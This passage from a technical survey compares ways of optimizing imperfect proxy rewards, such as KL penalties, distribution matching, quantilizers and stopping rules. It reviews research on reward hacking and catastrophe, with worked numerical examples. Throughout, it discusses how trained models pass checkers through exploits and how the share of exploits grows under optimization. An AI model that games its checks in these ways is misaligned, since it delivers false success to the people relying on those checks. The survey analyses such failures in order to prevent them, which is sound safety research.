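standard deviations, and they train the agent to maximize this lower bound. In Gans's example, the bound guarantees a rise in acceptability of 0.08 at β = 0.1 but allows a fall of 0.19 at β = 0.005. Those are the changes that actually occur, because with only three replies the true reward happens to be the worst case. A developer who knew the correlation could have used the bound to find the best β, without knowing which reply was the exploit.

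In tests on five environments, Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the original occupancy penalty. In one version of the method, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so developers can see which features would do the most damage if the proxy were wrong about them. All versions require an estimate of ρ, and the guarantee covers only agents that stay within the states and actions the reference policy already reaches. Outside them, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad even if the correlation is high on the reference policy's behaviour.

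## Fine-tuning a language model towards a stated distribution of outputs

With a KL penalty, the reward and the penalty's weight, β, determine the target distribution. Developers can instead specify the distribution they want and train a model to reproduce it. This lets them set targets that no score for a single output can express, because the targets apply to a whole collection of outputs, like the day's temperatures in the heating example.

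### Half of the biographies

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) worked with a version of GPT-2 that writes Wikipedia-style biographies. Only 7.4 percent of its biographies were about women, and the researchers wanted to raise that share to 50 percent.

Let φ(y) be 1 if biography y is about a woman and 0 if it isn't. Many distributions give φ an average of 0.5, including one that alternates between the same two biographies forever. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model π₀. They show that it has the form

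p(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ · φ(y)) / Z

where λ is a number that sets the proportion and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here λ = ln(0.926/0.074), or about 2.5, which makes every biography of a woman 12.5 times as likely relative to every biography of a man. The women's biographies keep their probabilities relative to one another, and so do the men's. If the original model had written about women 80 percent of the time, λ would be negative and would bring the share down to half, so the proportion works as a setpoint.

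A designer can set several proportions at once by giving each feature its own λ. There is then no simple formula for the λ values, so a program draws a large sample from the original model, reweights it, and adjusts every λ until the weighted averages meet their targets.

The formula can compare two finished biographies, but it can't generate one token by token, as a language model must. The second step therefore trains a network π to approximate p. It draws texts from the best approximation so far and calculates the ratio of each text's probability under p to its probability under that approximation. It then raises π's probability for each text in proportion to this ratio.

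| Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (on its own) | 50% | 7.4% | about 36% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | about 20% |
| Art | 40% | about 10% | 32% |
| Business | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Sports | 10% | 20% | 12% |

Khalifa and colleagues set the targets for the four professions together. The distribution p meets every target almost exactly, so the shortfalls come from the trained network. The shortfalls were larger when they asked for biographies that were all about scientists and half about women. The trained model wrote about scientists in 75 percent of its biographies and about women in 29 percent.

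A program labels the biographies it classes as being about women, so the labelled proportion is only a proxy for the true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1.4 of the original 7.4 percent are really biographies of men that the program has mislabelled. Reweighting treats all labelled texts alike, so when half of the output carries the label, 9.5 percent of all output is mislabelled and only about 40 percent is about women. As with the thermostat that has a lamp beside its sensor, better training brings the model closer to the wrong result but not past it. A model trained to maximize a reward for labelled biographies would go past half, and might end up producing whatever text triggers the label most reliably.

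### One score, maximized and matched

Khalifa and colleagues also ran 17 experiments in which every output had to meet a condition, such as containing a certain word or sounding very positive. The target in each was the original model restricted to texts that met the condition. For the positive-text condition, the researchers trained one model to match the target and another to maximize the same target probability as a reward. All 10,000 of the maximizer's samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. The matching model wrote varied praise. A third model was trained with a reward for positive texts and a KL penalty, and two sentences made up 80 percent of its samples.

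The matching models met their conditions less reliably. When training stopped, some of their texts still failed, though the share was falling.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) explains why reward maximization cannot express a target like "half of biographies should be about women". The reward scores one output at a time. If biographies of women earn a higher reward, a model that maximizes reward writes nothing else, and if they earn the same reward as other biographies, the reward doesn't favor any proportion. A KL penalty can produce an even split, but only if its coefficient β is set correctly, to about 0.4 in this example. Korbak and colleagues object that β, unlike a proportion, has no clear meaning of its own.

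They also compare how the two kinds of training work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an output earns the same reward however often the model produces it. In distribution matching, the training signal for output y is in effect

p(y) / π(y) − 1

The quantity p(y)/π(y) − 1 is positive when the model produces y too rarely, zero when the probability is right and negative when it is too high, much like the difference between the set temperature and the measured one in a thermostat. The average of p(y)/π(y) over the model's own outputs is always 1, so no policy can raise it, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this training does not maximize an average reward. Their contribution was to subtract the constant 1, a technique they borrowed from reinforcement learning, which made training more stable with small batches and brought the models closer to their targets.

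### Missing good replies or including bad ones

A network usually can't reproduce its target exactly, so the designers also have to decide which mistakes matter most. Suppose the target gives two good replies almost 50 percent each and a bad reply 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the network can only manage one of two approximations:

| Network | First good reply | Second good reply | Bad reply | D(target‖network) | D(network‖target) |
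|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Broad | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.35 | 1.46 |

Minimizing D(target‖network) selects the broad network, because this divergence is large when the network gives very little probability to outputs that are common in the target. Training with a KL penalty instead minimizes D(network‖target), which is large when the network often produces outputs that are very rare in the target, so it selects the narrow network.

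Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, developed f-DPG, a method that can minimize either of these or any other member of a large family of divergences. They compared four divergences on 13 tasks, which included reducing social bias and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best for every task. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, often struck a good balance. Training with it often achieved a lower D(target‖network) than training to minimize D(target‖network) directly, so the choice of divergence affects how well training works as well as where it should end. The differences persisted as model size increased from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

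### The original model, given that it passes

Many tasks have a pass-or-fail reward, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A natural target is the filtered model, the original model π₀ conditioned on passing. If the original passes with probability A, the filtered model gives each passing reply y probability π₀(y)/A and each failing reply probability zero. When A is 10 percent, each passing reply becomes ten times as likely, and the ratio between any two of them stays the same. A quantilizer with q = A has the same output distribution, so its 1/q limit on hidden costs applies here too.

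Generating replies until one passes gives a sample from the filtered model, but takes ten attempts on average in this example. Training is meant to produce such a reply on the first attempt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines why reinforcement learning often produces a different distribution.

Plain reward maximization can't single out the filtered model, because every distribution that contains only passing replies gets the maximum reward of 1. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all the original model's variety.

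A KL penalty breaks this tie. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the best policy passes at the rate

A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

and keeps the original ratios among passing replies. The rate approaches 100 percent only as β approaches zero, so the filtered model is a limit that no positive β reaches. To pass 90 percent of the time, a model that starts at 10 percent needs a β of 0.23, while one that starts at 50 percent needs about twice that. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the pass rate and calculating β from it, which turns the pass rate into a setpoint.

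Replacing the usual target with the filtered model doesn't work with this divergence either. D(network‖target) is infinite if the network gives any probability to a failing reply, and language models give every reply some probability.

### How a small β leads to collapse

These results assume that the network can represent the best policy. When it can't, training has to choose among imperfect policies, and Dymetman shows that the penalized reward of one exceeds that of another by

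(difference in pass rate) − β · (difference in divergence from the original)

Suppose one attainable policy gives varied replies, passes 90 percent of the time and has a divergence of 2. Another repeats a few memorized answers, passes 99 percent of the time and has a divergence of 5. The repetitive policy scores higher when β is below 0.03, because its 0.09 gain in pass rate then exceeds its extra divergence penalty of 3β. Lowering β to get closer to the filtered model therefore moves the policy away from it, since memorizing one correct answer is an easy way to pass almost every time.

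Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, which 9 of the 27 sequences do. The network's only input is the previous symbol, so it cannot use the first symbol when generating the last. With β at 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the network can produce by repeating the previous symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone, and with β at 0.01, 99.6 percent. The filtered model would have given about half of its probability to the other six passing sequences, which the trained network rarely produced.

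The same network could have come much closer to the target, but the version that minimized D(target‖network) passed only 39 percent of the time, barely more than the original's 35 percent. A network this limited can't produce outputs that are both varied and reliably correct. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction about real models, not a theorem.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a related failure in much larger models. Accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly in two model families and under five training recipes, two of which penalized drift. They attribute the drop to training that concentrates on one way of solving problems until the others become inaccessible. They also prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can't prevent this if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty.

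### Training on proofs

Unlike its reverse, D(target‖network) stays finite when the target is the filtered model, so training can minimize it directly. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, do this with a family of divergences that runs from D(target‖network), at α = 0, towards D(network‖target), as α approaches 1. For values in between, the training signal for a reply is

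(p(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1

with a cap of 10 to keep training stable. A failing reply always gets −1. A passing reply that the network produces at a tenth of its target rate gets 4.6 when α is 0.25, but only 0.002 when α is 0.999. At the higher setting all passing replies count almost equally, which amounts to the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. The lower setting gives extra weight to correct replies that have become too rare.

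The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They tested it on 200 new problems, with 256 attempts at each. They compared the results with those of several reinforcement-learning methods, including GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each reply relative to other replies to the same prompt.

GRPO greatly improved the success rate of single attempts, but once each model had 16 attempts per problem, the original model solved more problems. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model produced 16 identical proofs. With α at 0.25, the new method solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method, and its single attempts succeeded more often than the original model's. It lost the ability to solve only three problems. With α at 0.999, its single attempts succeeded about as often as GRPO's, but like GRPO it lost the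 ability to solve many hard problems.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested one task and one original model. They note that the methods that keep more variety follow the checker less strictly, which matters little in theorem proving but could be dangerous if the checker enforces a rule of conduct. Lean is a strict checker, so the experiment shows little about checkers that are easy to fool.

### Sampling in proportion to exponentiated reward

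When rewards take many values, filtering is no longer the obvious target. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, aim at the same target as a KL penalty does, the original model reweighted by exp(U/β). Their method minimizes the square of

ln Z + ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − U(y)/β

which is zero for every reply when the model matches the target. A small additional network learns to estimate Z for each prompt.

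Since the target is the same, any advantage must come from how training approaches it. In practice, FlowRL also divides the logarithm of π/π₀ by the reply's length in tokens, to keep long replies from destabilizing training. For replies of equal length, this is equivalent to dividing β by that length, so the distribution that training aims for is far more concentrated than the one in the formula.

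Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that the network for Z contributed almost nothing. When they replaced its estimates with random numbers, average accuracy in mathematics went from 35.6 to 36.2 percent. It also made training unstable. GFlowRL drops this network and estimates ln Z by averaging over the replies that the model has just written to the same prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the variety of its solutions as another language model rated it:

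| Method | Accuracy | Diversity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 48.4 percent, compared with 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. The gain was smaller with a 235-billion-parameter model, where GFlowRL scored 83.4 percent and GRPO 82.4, although GFlowRL trained for less than a third as many steps.

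These comparisons measure accuracy and diversity, not reward hacking. A model that produces varied solutions may also produce varied exploits of the reward, and a diversity score would count both.

FlowRL did not always preserve variety in tests. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* compares training methods on puzzles with many valid answers. On puzzles about cause and effect, models found 12.8 percent of the valid answers when trained with FlowRL, 16.0 percent with GRPO, and 43.9 percent with inverse probability scaling. This last method divides each reward by the outcome's share of the current sample. If seven of eight replies give one valid answer and the eighth gives another, the rare answer earns seven times as much per reply, so both answers get the same total credit. In theory, the probability of each outcome then becomes proportional to its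 reward.

### What happens to exploits

A filtered model keeps every reply that passes the filter, including those that pass by an exploit. Suppose the original model solves a task 0.1 percent of the time and passes by an exploit 0.4 percent of the time. Only 0.5 percent of its replies pass, so filtering makes each passing reply 200 times as likely. The filtered model then solves the task 20 percent of the time and uses the exploit 80 percent of the time.

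The same exploit is almost harmless on an easy task:

| Original solves the task | Original uses the exploit | Filtered model uses the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 80% |

As with a quantilizer, accepting a lower pass rate doesn't improve the ratio. With a setpoint of 50 percent for the pass rate, the model in the last row solves the task 10 percent of the time and cheats 40 percent of the time. Suppose that a solution is worth 1 and an exploit does harm h. At a pass rate m, the average value is

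m · (0.2 − 0.8 · h)

There are four exploits to each solution at every pass rate, so a higher pass rate is always better if h is less than a quarter and always worse if h is more than a quarter. The best pass rate is therefore either 100 percent or as low as possible. Over-optimization curves peak in between because the mix of good and bad replies changes as optimization continues.

Matching does prevent the ratio from getting worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves that when a maximizer trains on outcomes with equal rewards, the more common outcome gets larger updates. The exploit starts out four times as common as the honest solution, so if each is a single outcome, the exploit eventually replaces the solution. A model that matches the filtered distribution gets a negative training signal for the exploit once its share exceeds 80 percent.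 Filtering again with the same checker also leaves the ratio unchanged. Because the honest solution keeps its 20 percent share, ten attempts include at least one honest solution 89 percent of the time, and a person or a better checker could pick it out.

The effect of inverse probability scaling depends on how many distinct exploits there are. With one solution and one exploit, it would reduce the exploit's share from 80 to 50 percent. If there were nine different exploits instead, it would raise their combined share to 90 percent, however rare they were at first. According to the paper that proposes the method, greater diversity can preserve undesirable outcomes if the reward favours them.

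Improving the checker directly lowers the ratio of exploits to honest solutions. A checker that catches nine in ten exploits would reduce their share of the filtered model's outputs from 80 to 29 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent, the checker would have to catch 99.75 percent of them. Designers could also use Khalifa and colleagues' method to set the proportion of exploits to zero, but the feature φ would have to recognize exploits, and any it missed would keep their old ratio to the honest solutions.

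## The rules compared on one problem

Suppose that someone has to choose one of 1,000 options, each with a true value V and an error X, and sees only the proxy U = V + X. V and X are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The options could be job candidates with test scores, or a language model's replies with scores from a reward model. At first all 1,000 are equally likely, and each rule then selects in its own way:

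| Rule | Average true value | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest U | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Pick at random from the top 1 percent | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Reweight by exp(U/β), with β = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pick at random among options with U above 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Take the option with U nearest 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first rule is a maximizer and the second a quantilizer. The third gives the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. The fourth is a satisficer, and the last is a target-matcher in the strictest sense.

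The two columns are equal because V and X vary by the same amount, like ability and luck in the hiring example. If errors varied more, they would make up a larger share of U, but the share would be the same for every rule. A moderate target therefore lowers the error and the true value in the same proportion. It yields 1.8 units less true value than the maximizer, with no compensating benefit. With thin-tailed, independent errors, the maximizer is the best rule, and the case for a target must depend on errors of another kind.

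### One exploit in a thousand options

Now let each option have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, with an error of exactly 100. An exploit's true value still comes from the same bell curve, so it averages zero.

The maximizer picks an exploit whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. About 24 percent of ordinary options have a U above 1, so a random choice among all options above 1 is an exploit with probability 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 · 0.24), or 0.4 percent. The quantilizer's top 1 percent contains every exploit, so a tenth of its choices are exploits, the most that its bound allows. Exponential reweighting multiplies an exploit's weight by 148 when β is 20 and by 22,000 when β is 10.

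An exploit may also do damage that the proxy doesn't record. The last two columns subtract 10 or 100 from the true value of each exploit:

| Rule | Chance of an exploit | Average value, no damage | Average value, damage of 10 | Average value, damage of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest U | 63% | 1.0 | −5.3 | −62 |
| Random from top 1 percent | 10% | 1.7 | 0.7 | −8.3 |
| Random above 1 | 0.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
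| Nearest 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reweighting, β = 20 | 12% | 0.05 | −1.1 | −12 |
| Reweighting, β = 10 | 61% | 0.05 | −6.1 | −61 |
| Reweighting, β = 1, U capped at 5 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.4 | −4 |

The quantilizer does best if an exploit causes less than about 8 units of damage. The random choice above 1 does best if the damage is between about 8 and 99 units, and the option nearest 1 does best if the damage is greater. Someone choosing a rule would rarely know the damage in advance.

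Exponential reweighting does badly because a single β has to work for errors of very different sizes. A single exploit among the 1,000 options gets less than half of the probability only if β is above about 14.5, where the rule hardly distinguishes between ordinary options. Capping the proxy at 5 mostly solves this, because β can then be 1. The same cap barely helps the maximizer, which still picks an exploit 58 percent of the time because exploits tie for the top score. If the cap is lowered to 1 and ties are broken at random, the maximizer becomes the rule that picks at random from the options scoring above 1.

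A wider search raises the risk for the maximizer and for reweighting with β = 10. With 10,000 options, the maximizer almost always finds an exploit. Reweighting picks an exploit nearly whenever there is one, and its risk rises to about 95 percent. The risks of the other rules in the table stay about the same.

### An exploit that lands on the target

Exact matching, which takes the option nearest 1, avoided every exploit because an error of 100 always overshoots. Now suppose an exploit sets U to exactly 1, as when an employee who knows the quota edits the record to match it. Exact matching then picks an exploit whenever there is one, so its risk rises from zero to 63 percent. The maximizer's and the quantilizer's risks fall to practically zero, because the top 1 percent starts at about 3.3. The random choice among options at or above 1 still has a risk of 0.4 percent.

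Widening the target helps if the choice within it is random. About 4.4 percent of ordinary options have a U between 0.9 and 1.1. Choosing at random from that range selects the new exploit only 2.2 percent of the time and never selects one with an error of 100. The selected options still have an average true value of only about 0.5.

All these figures depend on exploits being rare. If people who know the rule turn half the options into exploits with an error of 100, the quantilizer always picks an exploit, and the random choice among options with U above 1 picks one 81 percent of the time. If they instead set the exploits' U to exactly 1, the random choice among options with U between 0.9 and 1.1 picks an exploit 96 percent of the time.

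### Which property stops which kind of gaming

Target-matching rules combine several properties, and each property protects against something different:

| Property | A rule that has it | Gaming it stops | Gaming it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable interior optimum | Thermostat set to 21 degrees | Inflating the proxy without end | Faking the proxy up to the target |
| Bounded payoff | Reward for satisfying needs | Letting one enormous error outweigh everything else | Tampering that collects the whole payoff; certainty-seeking |
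| Penalty for overshoot | Symmetric inflation target | Exploits that push the proxy past the target | Exploits that land on the target |
| No jump at the target | Pay per sale | Bunching just inside a threshold | Small false gains at every level |
| Random choice from a trusted reference | Quantilizer | Rare exploits, including ones nobody foresaw | Exploits that are common in the reference; harm that builds up over separate choices |

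The first property holds only if the target is attainable, since an unreachable setpoint makes a heater run at full power and causes windup. Choosing at random among options that score between 0.9 and 1.1 has every property in the table except the fourth. It resisted both exploits while they were rare, but it has a jump at each end of its range, so someone whose option scores 0.89 can make it acceptable by raising the score by 0.01.

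These results come from one small model. Several theorems about faulty proxies are more general, but only some apply to rules that aim at a target.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimize by any method. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

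In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, its true value is at least as high. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

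The robot has only eight possible sets of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also vary continuously, for example by cleaning a room with any probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's total reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Two rewards therefore give two sets of straight contour lines across the same space of policies. Unless the lines are parallel, some change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

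Considering only policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward doesn't help, because that region still contains such directions. So no aspiration level, however high, can make a proxy unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't merely copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also extends the negative result to agents that plan with a model of the world. If the model's errors change its ranking of policies, then on large sets of policies it must rank some pair in the wrong order. For these models, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee an interesting safe case.

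Hackability is a much weaker condition than harm. The bell-curve problem without exploits is hackable, because an option with V = 0 and X = 2 gets a higher proxy score than one with V = 1 and X = 0. Yet maximizing was the best rule there. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall.

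The theorem covers an agent that scores each state by −(U − c)², because that score is just another reward function. It is hackable too unless it happens to rank policies correctly. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that aims at an expected total, as SatisfIA's agents do, because its score isn't a weighted sum. But if the proxy's contour lines aren't parallel to the true reward's, policies on the proxy's contour at the target can still differ in true reward, even though they all meet the target.

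### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy may measure some things correctly and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement.

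Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. As the system moves resources towards the proxy, the true value rises and then falls:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The true value and the proxy must both rise with every attribute they include, and the agent must push the proxy as high as possible. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

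The recommender shows why an unlimited loss requires the third condition, that the agent can continually gain by reducing something. Because the recommender's constraint uses squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The system therefore stops at zero, and the final loss is only 1.9.

Setting a target for the proxy violates the second condition, so the theorem no longer applies. With a target of 10, the system can stop at the best point in the table. But it could also reach 10 with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, which gives a true value of 10. The system no longer has to sacrifice diversity and well-being to do best on its objective, but nothing in the objective favors preserving them.

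Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first forbids the agent from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, however, no gain is possible, because the starting levels already use all the resources.

The second remedy lets people replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each new proxy includes the attributes with the greatest sensitivity, meaning the extra true value per unit of resources. The sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so at the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity. Rewarding revenue and engagement is safe for a while, provided that the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the people should stop. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but people must be able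 to compare the sensitivities of all the attributes, including well-being, which was missing from the proxy because it is so hard to measure.

### When to stop optimizing

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping point from how far the proxy might be from the true reward. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which it increases fastest. The angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two disagree.

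Suppose that this angle is at most θ. An agent climbing by the steepest route first moves straight along the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its greatest possible rate. The true reward's direction may be up to θ further away, so the true reward could be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

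cos φ < sin θ

The agent should therefore stop when the proxy's rate of improvement drops below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the greatest possible rate. This rule has no fixed target level, because it depends on how fast the proxy is still improving.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 percent, depending on the size and type of environment.

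The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ, and a rare exploit can make it much larger. For a single choice among options, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between U and V. In the bell-curve problem, the correlation is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. One exploit in 1,000, with an error of 100, lowers the correlation to 0.29 and raises the angle to 73 degrees. A developer who checked 100 random options would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no exploit and would probably set θ to about 45 degrees. The agent would then continue until the rate fell to 71 percent of its maximum, but it would have to stop at 96 percent for the guarantee to hold.

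A small difference between the proxy reward and the true reward can also cause serious trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy gives a large reward for its goal and a small one for an intermediate step toward it. Pursuing the goal commits the agent to a very long time in a state that earns less than the intermediate step. An agent that maximizes its average proxy reward therefore stays at the intermediate step and never pursues the goal.

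### Limiting capability

A developer could try to avoid such failures by specifying the objective more carefully. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information this would take for an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. To keep the average true reward at or above a safety threshold s, the score must contain at least

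(1/a) · D(s‖b)

bits of information about what people want. Here a is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number b is slightly above the average true reward from maximizing a score unrelated to human wishes. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities of "yes".

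With s = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a = 0.000001, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or only 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts of data by assuming much more complicated outcomes. In their example of an agent that manages a company's software, specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the agent would need a list of millions or billions of them in case most proved unattainable.

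The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. Real preferences differ, since someone who dislikes one kind of blackout will probably dislike most others. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would remain very large, but they leave other forms of generalization to future work.

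This theorem still applies to an agent that aims at a moderate value, because the score can be any function of the outcome, including −(U − c)². The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes the score, so it doesn't cover a quantilizer.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the developer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimization let the agent do better than any policy chosen without information. The proof uses exponential reweighting and a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent bell-curve noise, much like U = V + X. With such a proxy, a little optimization always helps. In the bell-curve problem, for example, reweighting raises the average true value to 1/β.

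This shows that a suitable proxy exists, not that a developer's actual proxy is suitable. The independence of the noise is essential. With exploits in the bell-curve problem, the average true value initially changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and the true value. If each exploit does damage H, that is

1 − 0.1 · H

to a close approximation. When the damage exceeds about 10, even the slightest optimization makes things worse, so no amount of it is just right.

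### What counts as a catastrophe

A loss of 1.9 in the recommender example and a loss of everything people value are both failures, but only the second is a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which they define formally as the one with the shortest description. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if

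performance ≤ baseline − η · (baseline − orthogonal)

so a degree of 1 means losing everything that separates the present world from an arbitrary one. In a small grid world, they calculate a baseline of 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so a performance of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. They also discuss the building game Minecraft, where the baseline is a city that a player has worked on for a long time and the orthogonal value might be that of blocks placed at random. They argue informally that no very short program could describe a city worth having.

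The new definition replaces one from an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, in which Marklund and colleagues set the lower reference point at what a highly capable agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. They now call this problematic because whether that result is catastrophic depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious.

For the 1,000 options, we can set the scale's baseline at 0, the average value of an ordinary option, and its orthogonal value at −100, the result of an exploit that does 100 units of damage. The maximizer's average of −62 is catastrophic to degree 0.62, and the quantilizer's −8.3 to degree 0.08. The random choice above 1 averages 0.5, so it isn't catastrophic to any degree, although it has a 1 in 240 chance of losing everything. Because the definition uses averages, ordinary gains can offset a small enough chance of ruin.
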